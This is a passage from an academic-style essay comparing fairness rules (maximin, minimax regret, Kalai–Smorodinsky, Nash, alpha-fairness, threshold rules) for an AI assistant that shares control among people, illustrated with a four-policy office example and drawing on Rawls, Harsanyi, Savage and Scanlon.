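In the office example, Policy 2 is a best reply once the opponent picks the colleague at least 62.5% of the time. Policy 2 gives both people 3 bits, so the opponent gains nothing by switching between them. At 62.5%, the colleague counts about 1.67 times as much as the manager, the weight at which Policy 2 starts to have the highest weighted sum. Maximin is therefore equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum whose weights come from the problem rather than from the designer.

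The full game has too many policies to list, so Zhang and Shah start with one policy and one person, solve that small game, and check whether either player could do better with a choice left out of it. They add any such choice and repeat until neither player can improve.

The methods were tested on a simulated factory line in which neighbouring work cells can pass resources to each other. With four cells and 20 units of resources, maximising the sum gave the cells scores of 117, 184, 291 and 444. The maximin policy gave each cell 251, so the lowest score more than doubled while the total fell by less than 4%. With five cells and ten units, the game method took 49 seconds and the linear programme took 90 minutes, but the game method's approximations left the lowest score about 7% below the optimum.

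The factory suits maximin because the worst-performing cell largely determines the output of the whole line. In an office, protecting the colleague may not raise productivity. The methods also require a fixed reward for each state and action. A person's empowerment depends on how the assistant will behave in future, so for empowerment the methods give an approximation at best.

Later work also makes leximin easier to compute. *Robust and fair work allocation* describes finding a leximin solution by solving a series of maximin problems. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) reduces the search for a leximin-optimal lottery to maximising a utilitarian sum, so designers can reuse tools built for utilitarian optimisation. However, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that optimising only the lowest utility often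 gives inefficient results overall.

### A billion dollars against a penny

Harsanyi had made the moral version of that objection in 1975. In his best-known example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate. This is doubtful if we compare outcomes, as the formal definition does. One patient dies of pneumonia either way, so leximin favours treating the otherwise healthy patient, who would live longer with the drug.

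Another of his examples is harder for defenders of maximin to answer. A society has leftover resources that it cannot divide, and it can use them either to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give someone with a severe learning disability training that might teach them to tie their shoelaces. The second person is worse off whatever happens, so maximin requires the training, however small its benefit and however much the first person loses.

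The same result can occur in the office example. If a policy gave the manager 60 bits and the colleague 2.99, maximin would still select Policy 2, which gives them 3 bits each. The manager would lose 57 bits so that the colleague could gain 0.01.

Rawls had raised this problem himself, asking whether a billion dollars for the better-off should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answered that such choices don't arise under real institutions. Equal liberties, open positions and a competitive economy limit how large the gaps become, and raising the prospects of the better-off also raises those of the worst-off, up to a point. Where gains spread through society in this way, the difference principle and average utility lead to much the same policies.

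In 1974 Rawls added that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept. He argued that a health service faces the same choice on a large scale when it decides whether to put hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit most before hundreds of thousands who are hopelessly ill, and he asked how many people it would take for morality to change.

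Harsanyi is right that the number of people affected can't matter by itself, but Rawls had a better reason for the restriction in his 1971 book. He applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, because people are born into it and it shapes their prospects from the start. He warned that the same principles might not suit private associations or everyday customs.

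An assistant's everyday choices therefore fall outside the difference principle as Rawls meant it. When an assistant books rooms, it hands out amounts of something among given individuals, and Rawls said that social justice is not a matter of doing that. He also compared the long-term prospects of whole social positions, so the person with the fewest bits this week may be far from the least advantaged. His argument is more relevant to a default rule built into assistants across many workplaces, because people can't easily avoid such a rule and it may affect what they can do for years.

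A designer can still adopt maximin for a single office, but can't use Rawls's answer to Harsanyi to defend it, because scheduling could involve a choice where a tiny gain for one person means a large loss for another.

### People whom the assistant can hardly help

Maximin compares how well off people are under each policy, not how much the assistant could have done for them. Suppose the visitor to the office has 0.51 bits under Policy 1 and 0.5 under each of the others. The visitor has the least under every policy, so both maximin and leximin select Policy 1, the worst of the four for the colleague. A difference of 0.01 bits to someone whom no policy can help much therefore determines the policy for everyone. Minimax regret still selects Policy 3, because the visitor's regret never exceeds 0.01 bits and so doesn't affect the choice.

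## The case for the smallest worst regret

Minimax regret is a rule for keeping the largest shortfall from an ideal as small as possible. Statisticians developed it for a single person who has to act without knowing which of several possible states the world is in, or how probable each state is. Applying the rule to several people means replacing the states with people, and some of the original reasons for the rule then no longer hold.

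### A ladder that may be broken

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). He illustrates it in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) with a ladder that may be defective. The owner can throw it away and buy a new one, which has a utility of −1 whether or not the old ladder is sound. Or they can use it, which has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because they are injured. A third option is to run a free test that is wrong one time in a hundred, and use the ladder only if it passes.

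| Choice | Payoff if defective | Payoff if sound | Regret if defective | Regret if sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace it | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Follow the test | −1.09 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Regret is the best payoff possible in a given state minus the payoff received. If the ladder is sound, the best payoff is 1 and replacing it yields −1, so the regret of replacing it is 2.

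An owner who looks only at the worst payoff will replace the ladder whatever the test shows, because −1 is slightly better than −1.09. No fallible test, however accurate, could change their mind. Savage thought this absurd, and it was his main reason for applying the minimax rule to regrets instead of payoffs, as his predecessor Abraham Wald had done. An owner who minimises the largest regret follows the test. (Savage himself called the quantity "loss". He found "regret" too emotional, and thought it might suggest that people always find out what they missed.)

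The rule still ignores how likely each state is. Savage's example is an even-money bet on whether petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it could be equally large mistakes, so the rule recommends tossing a coin, though he expected his readers to think betting against obsolescence a very sound investment. He defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb, for cases where the largest regret it allows is small. Someone who follows the rule can then tell critics that it risks only a small loss, which is often not true of the critics' own plans.

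### The same rule for a group

Savage also adapted the rule to a group that has to act together. The members agree on how good each outcome would be but disagree about how likely it is. He compares them to a jury, whose members take their values from the law but may differ about the facts. Write I(f; i) for the utility that member i expects from act f. That member's loss is

L(f; i) = max I(f′; i) − I(f; i),

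where the maximum runs over all available acts f′. The group minimax rule picks the act whose largest loss, taken over members, is smallest.

In one of his examples, Peter and Paul have to place a joint bet on which side won a large vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. If they toss a coin, each believes they have a 50% chance of betting on the wrong side. If they follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each believes that chance is only about 0.08%, because he expects the sample to prove him right. They can therefore agree to use the sample without either changing his mind.

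Savage gives several reasons why a group might accept the rule. When the largest loss is small, no member will feel that the group is making a serious mistake. No alternative would give every member a smaller loss than the largest loss under the rule. And in many problems the rule gives every member the same loss, which may make it seem fair.

He also raises serious objections. He calls the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. Members might also lie about their beliefs to get the decision they want. And once Peter and Paul have seen the sample, one of them will probably wish he could get out of the agreement.

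### Every regret is real

Peter and Paul disagree only about a fact, and they win or lose the bet together. In the office, the manager and the colleague want different things even when they agree on all the facts. To apply the rule to them, we replace the unknown states of the world with people and keep the formula the same. But only one state turns out to be true, so the owner of the ladder will bear only one of the two possible regrets. In the office, both regrets occur in the same week under Policy 3, with the manager falling 1 bit short of their ideal and the colleague 1.2 bits short of theirs.

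This removes the statistician's excuse for ignoring the smaller regrets, which is that without probabilities there is no obvious way to average over states. A designer who knows that two people use the office could add their regrets, which would lead to Policy 1. Anyone who declines to do so needs a moral reason. They also need to compare one person's bits with another's, which the owner of the ladder never had to do.

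The change also makes an old technical complaint more serious. Savage describes a statistical problem, estimating a proportion from a very large sample, in which the minimax estimate is at most 0.64% better than the usual one. It is better only when the true proportion is close to a half, and worse once the proportion is 0.04 or more away from a half. A statistician can hope to avoid the cases where it is worse, but when the cases are people, someone bears the loss. Suppose a new policy gave the manager 4.85 bits and the colleague 1.82, for regrets of 1.15 and 1.18. Minimax regret ranks it above Policy 3, so the manager loses 0.15 bits for certain so that the colleague can gain 0.02.

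Research on clinical trials shows how much depends on whether the maximum is taken over states of the world alone or over people too. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, study how many people to enrol from each group in a population when nobody yet knows how well a treatment works for any of them. Enrolling more people from a group lowers the chance of later giving that group the wrong treatment. They first add up the groups' regrets, weighted by population, and minimize the total under the worst possible set of treatment effects. If results are equally variable in all groups, the number enrolled from each group should then be proportional to its population share raised to the power 2/3. With 1,000 places and groups that make up 80% and 20% of the population, that means about 716 and 284. In a second version, which they call egalitarian,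 they take the maximum over groups as well as over treatment effects. Each group then gets 500 places, even though the smaller group is only 20% of the population.

Some work on multi-agent AI still uses the older version. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes an agent that has to cooperate with partners it has never met. Training can minimise the agent's largest regret over the partners it might be given. This kind of method treats the partners as possible circumstances for the agent and does not measure what each of them loses, so it can be robust without being fair to anyone.

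### Finding the policy

For an assistant, minimax regret over persons means choosing the policy π that minimises

maxᵢ [Eᵢ* − Eᵢ(π)].

The largest regrets under Policies 1 to 4 are 2, 3, 1.2 and 2, so minimax regret selects Policy 3. The colleague has the largest regret under Policies 1 and 3, and the manager has it under Policies 2 and 4, so the rule doesn't fix in advance who needs protection.

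An assistant can find the policy in two steps:

1. For each person i, plan as if nobody else mattered, and record the result as their ideal value Eᵢ*.
2. Find the smallest number t for which some policy satisfies Eᵢ(π) ≥ Eᵢ* − t for every person.

The second step gives each person a floor t bits below their own ideal, then raises all the floors together by lowering t. At t = 2, the manager's floor is 4 bits and the colleague's is 1, and Policies 1, 3 and 4 meet both. At t = 1.5, the floors are 4.5 and 1.5, and only Policy 3 still meets both, which it does until t drops below 1.2.

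With n people, this takes n + 1 rounds of planning. If each person collects fixed rewards, as in Zhang and Shah's factory, the second step is almost the same linear programme as theirs, but each person's total must reach their own minimum instead of a common one. Empowerment is not a fixed reward, so the method is only approximate here too.

Like maximin, the rule needs a tie-breaker, because a policy that gave (4.8, 1.8) would have the same largest regret as Policy 3 but be worse for the manager. Savage paired his rule with a principle of admissibility, which for a group amounts to requiring Pareto optimality. Another solution is to compare the next-largest regrets when the largest are tied, following leximin.

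### Before and after the draw

If the assistant can randomise, it can do slightly better than Policy 3. Suppose it chooses Policy 2 with probability p and Policy 3 otherwise. The manager's expected regret is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and the colleague's is 1.2(1 − p). Both equal 1.125 bits when p = 1/16.

No other lottery over the four policies has a lower maximum regret. If the manager's regret has a weight of 0.375 and the colleague's 0.625, the weighted averages for Policies 1 to 4 are 1.25, 1.125, 1.125 and about 1.19. Every lottery therefore has a weighted average of at least 1.125, and the larger of its two regrets is never below that average.

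An expected regret of 1.125 is an average over possible draws, and one time in sixteen the manager gets Policy 2 and a regret of 3 bits. Diana, Dick and colleagues (2020) distinguish fairness before a draw from fairness after it in *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design*. They study an investment firm that serves many customers with only a few portfolios. Each customer has a limit on the risk they will take, and their regret is the return on a portfolio made for them alone minus the return on the best one offered within that limit. The firm wants to keep the largest average regret of any group of customers as small as possible. A fixed set of portfolios that achieves this is fair ex post, meaning after any draw. A lottery over sets of portfolios can be fair ex ante, meaning in expectation before the draw, but it guarantees nothing about the set the firm ends up offering.

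The difference between a fixed choice and a lottery can be large. Suppose there are two groups, one more cautious than the other, and the firm offers a single portfolio. If the portfolio is risky, the cautious group can't use it and keeps its money in cash. If it is safe, the other group misses out on higher returns. When the two regrets are equal, a coin toss between the portfolios halves the largest expected regret. Diana and colleagues prove that, in general, with n groups, the largest regret under the best fixed choice can be n times that under the best lottery. They also show that the firm can always match the lottery by offering more products. With two groups, a fixed set of twice as many portfolios does at least as well.

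They find good lotteries with a game much like Zhang and Shah's. In each round, the imaginary opponent puts more weight on the groups with high regret. The average of the designer's choices over many rounds comes close to the best lottery.

Diana and colleagues recommend ex ante fairness for designers who make the same decision repeatedly and can vary it. The office fits this description if the assistant draws a new policy every week, but scheduling Policy 2 for every sixteenth week would be simpler and give the same averages without a random draw. If one draw settles the policy for years, the case for the lottery is weak, because it lowers the largest expected regret by only 0.075 bits and exposes the manager to a regret of 3.

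### Splitting the loss equally

With that lottery, the manager and the colleague fall short of their ideals by the same amount. Bargaining theorists call this outcome the equal-loss solution, which Youngsub Chun proposed in 1988. In a bargaining problem, several parties must agree on one of several possible outcomes, and a solution is a general rule for picking it. Theorists defend a solution by listing properties that a good rule should have and showing which rule has them. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, use this approach to compare ways of training one prediction model for several groups of people, and equate minimising the largest group regret with Chun's solution.

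The equal-loss solution has these properties:

- *Weak Pareto optimality.* No available outcome is better for everyone. This permits the kind of tie described above, in which one person could gain at no cost to the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- *Translation invariance.* Adding a constant to one person's figure under every option does not change which option the rule picks.
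- *A limited form of monotonicity.* If new options appear but nobody's ideal value changes, nobody ends up with less. This requires lotteries, or some other way to divide gains finely.

Translation invariance is the most important of these for an assistant. Suppose the colleague has a private meeting room worth one extra bit whatever the assistant does. Their levels and ideal value all rise by 1, so their regrets stay the same. Minimax regret still picks Policy 3, but maximin switches from Policy 2 to Policy 4. An assistant that follows minimax regret therefore needs to know only what it can affect, not how much control people have in the rest of their lives. But someone with very little control elsewhere gets no extra consideration, which Rawls would have thought a serious fault.

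The solution also lacks some attractive properties. Han and colleagues note that it is not scale-invariant, so the choice can depend on the units we use for each person. It also fails independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that removing unchosen options should not change the choice.

Minimax regret minimises the largest regret and doesn't require everyone's regret to be equal. The regret of the visitor in the office can never exceed 0.01 bits, so equality would require the assistant to bring the manager and the colleague within 0.01 bits of their ideals, which is impossible. Diana and colleagues point out that minimising the largest regret leaves every group at least as well off as forcing the regrets to be equal. If a policy gives everyone the same regret r, the largest regret under the minimax policy is at most r, so nobody is worse off.

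### The strongest complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a moral reason for considering each person's complaint separately. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only on their own behalf, so several people can't pool small complaints to outweigh one large one. In one of his examples, equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is in great pain, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon says they must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

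This supports the overall form of minimax regret, in which we judge each policy by the strongest complaint any one person can make against it. It doesn't show that regret is the right measure of a complaint, and there are two important differences.

A complaint in Scanlon's sense is a reason, and its strength depends on what is at stake for the person. Under Policy 2, the manager has a regret of 3 bits, but most of it comes from being unable to reserve nearly all the rooms. The colleague could fairly reply that the manager was never entitled to that. Regret also treats a fall from 64 options to 32 as equal to a fall from 2 options to 1, even though the second leaves the person with no choice.

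Someone who objects to a principle also has to show that some alternative would be easier for others to accept. But regret compares every policy with the person's own ideal, even if that ideal would be terrible for everyone else.

Suppose we still measure complaints in bits but compare two policies at a time. The manager would lose 1 bit if we moved from Policy 1 to Policy 3, and the colleague would forgo 0.8 bits if we stayed with Policy 1, so the manager has the stronger complaint and Policy 1 wins. It beats Policies 2 and 4 in the same way, because with two people, the policy preferred by whoever stands to lose more bits always has the larger total. A contractualist who measures complaints like this therefore agrees with the utilitarian about the office. To protect the colleague, they have to argue that a bit matters more to someone who has few, or that each person's ideal is the right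 standard of comparison. Minimax regret assumes the second of these, and Scanlon's theory contains no argument for it.

Not adding up complaints makes a difference once there are more people. Suppose a hundred colleagues share the office and each gets the colleague's number of bits. Policy 3 leaves each of them with a regret of 1.2 and the manager with 1, for a total of 121. Policy 2 leaves the manager with a regret of 3 and everyone else with none. Minimax regret still picks Policy 3, because 1.2 is less than 3. Savage called this feature undemocratic. It is easy to accept in Jones's case, where one person is in agony and the others would miss part of a match, but much harder here, where a hundred colleagues each give up 40% as much as the manager would.

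### Whoever has most to lose

Minimax regret does well on the examples that count against maximin. It would let the manager have 60 bits even though the colleague would lose 0.01, and in Harsanyi's example it would favour the student with a gift for mathematics, who has more to lose.

The drawback is that people who can gain a great deal strongly influence the outcome. Suppose Policy 1 gave the manager 8 bits instead of 6. The manager's regrets under Policies 1 to 4 would become 0, 5, 3 and 4, while the colleague's regret under Policy 1 would still be 2. Minimax regret would now choose Policy 1, which leaves the colleague with less control than the idle assistant does. The same happens whenever the manager's ideal is above 7 bits. The colleague's level varies only between 1 and 3 bits under the four policies, so their regret never exceeds 2, and any policy that gives the manager a regret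 above 2 is judged by the manager's regret alone. Nozick's utility monster does almost as well under this rule as under the sum.

The same result can occur with the original numbers. If only Policies 1 and 2 were available, their largest regrets would be 2 and 3, and the rule would select Policy 1.

Han and colleagues found this problem in real data. They used a single model to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Age is roughly ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers, so that group had far more to lose from a model that didn't suit it. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over a simple baseline prediction. For white workers, the model was worse than the baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues therefore measure each group's gain as a share of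 what was possible for it.

An assistant on a hospital ward could do more harm in this way. If it takes away a patient's choice of whether to call a nurse, the patient's regret is only 1 bit, so the assistant would put any member of staff with more than 1 bit at stake first. Villin and colleagues suggest maximising the worst outcome when results below some threshold are unacceptable, as with casualties in surgery, and minimising regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. Their advice is about uncertainty over partners, but it also makes sense for choices that affect several people. Regret is a reasonable measure when everyone will have a tolerable amount of control in any case, but a poor one when somebody might lose a choice they can't do without.

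### Options nobody chooses

The standard objection to minimax regret is older than its use for fairness. Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option can change which of the old options the rule picks, even if the new one is not chosen. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1954) lists conditions that a rule for choosing under uncertainty might satisfy, and minimax regret violates the condition that a new option should not change the ranking of the old ones. Savage gives the example of a customer who decides to buy a duck instead of a chicken because he learns that the butcher also has geese.

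We can see the effect in the office example by adding a Policy 5, which reserves nearly everything for the colleague and gives (1, 5). The colleague's ideal value then becomes 5.

| Policy | Level | Regret with Policy 5 available | Largest regret before | Largest regret now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (6, 1) | (0, 4) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (3, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (5, 1.8) | (1, 3.2) | **1.2** | 3.2 |
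| 4 | (4, 2.3) | (2, 2.7) | 2 | **2.7** |
| 5 | (1, 5) | (5, 0) | – | 5 |

The choice moves from Policy 3 to Policy 4. The manager loses 1 bit and the colleague gains half a bit because of a policy that the assistant never adopts. The other two rules' choices don't change. Policy 5 has a total of 6 bits, so Policy 1 still has the largest total. Policy 5's lower value is 1, so maximin still picks Policy 2.

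This gives people a reason to interfere with the list of options. A colleague gains by getting Policy 5 onto the list, even though nobody would ever agree to that policy, and a manager could do the same with a policy that gives the manager even more than Policy 1 does. The problem can also arise when nobody is trying to cheat, because an assistant considers whatever policies its planning software finds. If a more thorough search finds an extreme policy that an earlier one missed, the assistant may start treating people differently even though nothing in the office has changed.

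Defenders can reply that what a person gives up depends on what was available. Adding Policy 5 raises the colleague's shortfall under Policy 3 from 1.2 bits to 3.2 bits, measured against the best available policy for them. The colleague is then sacrificing more for the manager's sake, so it is reasonable for the manager to give up more in return. Savage makes a similar point about groups. A single customer who switches to duck on learning that goose is available is being inconsistent, but a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after the same news, because it changes what some members are giving up.

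Defenders of minimax regret can add that a new policy changes the regrets of the existing ones only if it raises someone's ideal value. A policy that raises nobody's ideal may itself be chosen, but it can't change how the existing ones compare with each other.

The reply is convincing when the person might reasonably have hoped for the new option. Policy 5 is not such an option. It leaves the manager with 1 bit, less than the idle assistant would, so the manager could object to it as strongly as the colleague can object to Policy 1. A complaint about missing out on such a policy has little weight in Scanlon's theory, but minimax regret counts it in full.

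A designer could deal with this by calculating the ideal values only from policies that leave nobody worse off than the idle assistant does. That excludes Policies 1 and 5 from the calculation, so the manager's ideal becomes 5 bits and the colleague's stays at 3. The largest regrets under Policies 2, 3 and 4 are then 2, 1.2 and 1, and the assistant picks Policy 4 whether or not Policy 5 is on the list. The choice now depends on the reference policy instead. If the designer compared policies with a random assistant that left the manager with 0.5 bits and the colleague with 1.5, Policy 5 would count again, the colleague's ideal would return to 5, and the assistant would pick Policy 2.

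## Rules between the sum and the worst case

Minimax regret can leave someone with less control than the idle assistant would, because it compares losses in bits and some people have many more bits to lose. Relative improvement avoids this by comparing shares of what each person could gain over the reference policy:

ρᵢ(π) = [Eᵢ(π) − Eᵢ(π_ref)] / [Eᵢ* − Eᵢ(π_ref)].

The rule picks the policy whose smallest share is largest. In the office, the manager could gain at most 4 bits over the idle assistant, and the colleague at most 1.5.

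| Policy | Manager's share | Colleague's share | Smaller share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | −33% | −33% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 53% | **50%** |

Policy 4 wins, although no weighted sum could select it. If the assistant could randomise, it would do slightly better by choosing Policy 2 about 42% of the time and Policy 3 otherwise, which gives each person an expected share of 54%.

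The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed this rule for two-party bargaining in 1975. The philosopher David Gauthier reached much the same rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Each party first claims the most they could get without pushing anyone else below the starting point, then gives up part of it. The manager can claim only the 5 bits of Policy 3, because Policy 1 leaves the colleague with less than the idle assistant does. A person's relative concession is the share of their claimed gain that they give up, and Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession minimizes the largest relative concession. Under Policy 4, the manager concedes 33% and the colleague 47%. Under every other policy, somebody concedes at least 67% and can object that a smaller concession would have been enough.

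### Why nobody falls below the reference

Under minimax regret, everyone's floor is the same number of bits below their ideal. The colleague's ideal is only 1.5 bits above what the idle assistant gives them, so a floor 2 bits below that ideal is also below the idle level. This happened when Policy 1 gave the manager 8 bits and minimax regret selected it.

Under the relative rule, everyone's floor is the same fraction of the way down from their ideal to their reference value. If that fraction is at most 100%, nobody's floor is below their reference value. When the manager can get up to 8 bits, the rule still picks Policy 4, where the smaller of the two shares is now 33%. Policy 1 can't win however large the manager's ideal becomes, because it gives the colleague a negative share, while the other three policies give both people positive shares.

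Han and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee. If the assistant could choose the reference policy, everyone's share would be zero, so the highest achievable minimum share can't be negative. In the office, the assistant can't stay idle, but the guarantee still holds if some available policy is better than the reference for everybody. Without such a policy the guarantee fails, and if every option harms someone, no rule can prevent that harm.

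### One model for several groups

Han and colleagues treat the groups that share a prediction model as parties to a negotiation, an idea that also applies to assistants. Each group's payoff is its accuracy, and if the groups fail to agree, they all get a simple baseline prediction. Under this framing, existing ways of training such a model match known solutions from bargaining theory.

| What the rule optimises | Name in bargaining theory | Choice in the office |
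| --- | --- | --- |
| The lowest level | Rawlsian | Policy 2 |
| The smallest gain over the reference | Egalitarian | Policy 2 |
| The largest regret | Equal loss | Policy 3 |
| The smallest relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Policy 4 |
| The product of gains over the reference | Nash | Policy 4 |

They also mention a family of rules, due to Po-Lung Yu, that connects the sum to minimax regret. It minimises

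(Σ regretᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the total regret, and minimizing it selects Policy 1. As p grows, the largest regret counts for more, until in the limit it is the only one that counts. In the office, a slight extra emphasis on large regrets is enough to change the choice to Policy 3, which happens once p is above about 1.16.

In the North Dakota case, minimax regret gives white workers −74% of their possible improvement and non-white workers 82%, while the relative rule gives both groups 57%. The possible improvement for non-white workers was about ten times as large, so in absolute terms they lose roughly twice as much from switching to the relative rule as white workers gain. Someone who thinks a unit of accuracy matters equally to everyone could reasonably object to the switch.

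The problem is common enough to matter. Han and colleagues predicted incomes in all fifty US states from one characteristic at a time, dividing workers by race or sex. In 26% of the 400 combinations, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other, and the possible gains were close to equal in only 27%. When they predicted the incomes of men and women in North Dakota from education, minimax regret gave women 58% of their possible improvement and left men 28% below the baseline. In Hawaii, with age as the predictor, neither group fell below the baseline, but white workers got 78% of their possible improvement and non-white workers got 24%.

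They chose these states for detailed comparison because the imbalances there were large. The imbalances shrink when the model uses all four characteristics together. In California, the ratio between men's and women's possible gains fell from about 1.9 with marital status alone to 1.22 with all four. In North Dakota, white workers still had only about a third as much to gain as non-white workers.

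### What the relative rule gives up

Kalai and Smorodinsky defended their rule with four properties that no other rule for two parties combines: Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Individual monotonicity means that new options can't make a party worse off if the reference and the other party's ideal stay the same.

The proof assumes that the parties can divide gains finely, for example with lotteries. Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that no rule has all four properties when there are more than two parties. The leximin version satisfies a weaker form of monotonicity and the other three properties.

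Han and colleagues compare the rules on these and other properties, and suggest that designers first decide which ones matter in their case. The main differences are:

| Property | Relative improvement | Nash product | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | weak form only |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Individual monotonicity | yes | no | no |
| Removing unchosen options changes nothing | no | yes | no |

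The last row shows a weakness of the relative rule, which uses ideal values just as minimax regret does. If we add Policy 5, which gives (1, 5), the colleague's ideal rises to 5 bits and their share under Policy 4 falls to 23%. Policy 2 now has the highest minimum share, 25%, so the choice changes even though nobody adopts Policy 5. Gauthier's limit on claims avoids this because Policy 5 leaves the manager with less than the idle assistant does. The colleague therefore can't base a claim on it, and the choice stays at Policy 4.

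Scale invariance also has a drawback. Suppose a visitor has 0.5 bits with the idle assistant and under every policy except Policy 3, which gives them 0.51. That hundredth of a bit is all the visitor could gain, so their share is 100% under Policy 3 and zero under the others. The relative rule then picks Policy 3, and the colleague loses half a bit so that the visitor can gain 0.01. Under minimax regret, the visitor would not affect the choice. On a hospital ward, scale invariance works in the patient's favour. If the patient has only one bit at stake, the choice of whether to call a nurse, the relative rule treats losing that bit as losing everything the patient could have had.

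The rule's choice also depends heavily on the reference. If the idle assistant left the colleague with 0.5 bits instead of 1.5, their share under Policy 3 would be 52%, and the rule would pick that policy over Policy 4. The colleague would then end up with 1.8 bits instead of 2.3 because they started with less. This is a serious problem when the starting point is unfair. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that a principle that gives people what they can extract from their bargaining position is not a conception of justice.

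Han and colleagues accept that the result depends on the baseline, and say that changing the baseline creates a different bargaining problem. They recommend a simple default fixed in advance, and advise against using a compromise as the default, since a group satisfied with it would have no reason to bargain. This is good advice for a prediction model, where the average income is an obvious default. An assistant has no equally obvious default, because doing nothing and acting at random can leave people in very different positions.

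### Multiplying the gains

John Nash's bargaining solution (1950) considers only policies under which nobody loses, which excludes Policy 1. For each remaining policy, it multiplies people's gains over the reference, then picks the policy with the largest product. The products are 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for Policy 2, 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for Policy 3 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for Policy 4, so Policy 4 wins again, though narrowly.

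Changing one person's units multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so it doesn't change the choice. Ideal values don't appear in the formula, so Policy 5 has no effect either. The product also depends on how much everyone gains, while the relative rule depends only on the smallest share. Doubling one person's gain exactly offsets halving another's, and a policy that leaves somebody with almost no gain scores close to zero.

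The Nash rule's weakness is that improving a policy can leave someone worse off. Suppose better software improves Policy 3 for both people, from (5, 1.8) to (5.5, 2). The product of gains under Policy 3 is now 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the Nash rule switches from Policy 4 to Policy 3, and the colleague drops from 2.3 bits to 2. The relative rule stays with Policy 4, because the improved Policy 3 still gives the colleague only a third of their possible gain.

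If the colleague had half a bit when the assistant was idle, the Nash rule would also switch to Policy 3. Someone with a poor fallback does badly in both kinds of bargaining.

### A dial from the sum to the worst-off

Other rules leave out the reference and make the aversion to inequality adjustable. Alpha-fairness, which Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced in 2000 for sharing capacity in computer networks, maximises

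W_α = Σ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where xᵢ is what person i gets and α is a number the designer chooses. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm takes its place:

W₁ = Σ log xᵢ.

At α = 0, the rule maximises the sum. At α = 1, it is proportional fairness, which maximises the product of what people get and coincides with the Nash rule if x is the gain over the reference. As α goes to infinity, the rule becomes maximin, where only the lowest value matters.

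If x is a person's level in bits, the office gives:

| α | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 0.16 | Policy 1 |
| About 0.16 to 0.88 | Policy 3 |
| About 0.88 to 1.29 | Policy 4 |
| Above about 1.29 | Policy 2 |

Each of the four policies is best for some α. A weighted sum never selected Policy 4 because its weights are fixed in advance. Here, an extra bit for a person who already has x bits has weight x^(−α), so it counts for less as x grows. The formula is the same for everyone, and the colleague's gains get more weight only because the colleague has fewer bits.

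When α is below 1, someone with zero bits lowers the score by a finite amount, so large enough gains to others can make up for it. When α is 1 or more, the score falls to minus infinity, so the assistant would never take away someone's last bit of control if it could avoid doing so, however much everyone else would lose. This suits the patient who might lose the ability to call a nurse. But if one person has zero bits under every policy, every policy scores minus infinity, and the designer needs another way to choose.

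The result also depends on what the designer chooses as x. If x is the number of options, proportional fairness (α = 1) maximises the product of people's options, which is the same as maximising the sum of their bits. An assistant that adds up bits is therefore using α = 1 for options but α = 0 for bits. Two designers who agree on α can still disagree about the office if they measure x differently.

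### Switching between the sum and maximin

A designer may find it hard to say what α = 0.9 means to the people affected. Threshold rules replace α with a number in the same units as the outcomes. J. N. Hooker and H. P. Williams proposed one in 2012, with decisions about health care in mind. For two people, it scores a policy by

- the sum of their levels, if the levels differ by at least Δ;
- twice the lower level plus Δ, if they differ by less.

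The rule favours the worse-off person until this requires too great a sacrifice from the other, and Δ sets the limit. A designer who accepts most of Rawls's view could use it to avoid the result in Harsanyi's example, where maximin gives one person a trivial benefit and imposes an enormous loss on another.

In the office, the rule selects Policy 1 when Δ is below 1 bit and Policy 2 when it is above. It never selects Policy 3 or 4, so the designer has to choose between the two extremes. The colleague has 1 bit when Δ is just below the threshold and 3 bits when it is just above.

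A designer can also switch in the opposite direction, adding up levels while people are fairly close and ignoring any part of the better-off person's level that is more than Δ above the worse-off person's. For two people, the score is then

2 × (lower level) + min(difference, Δ).

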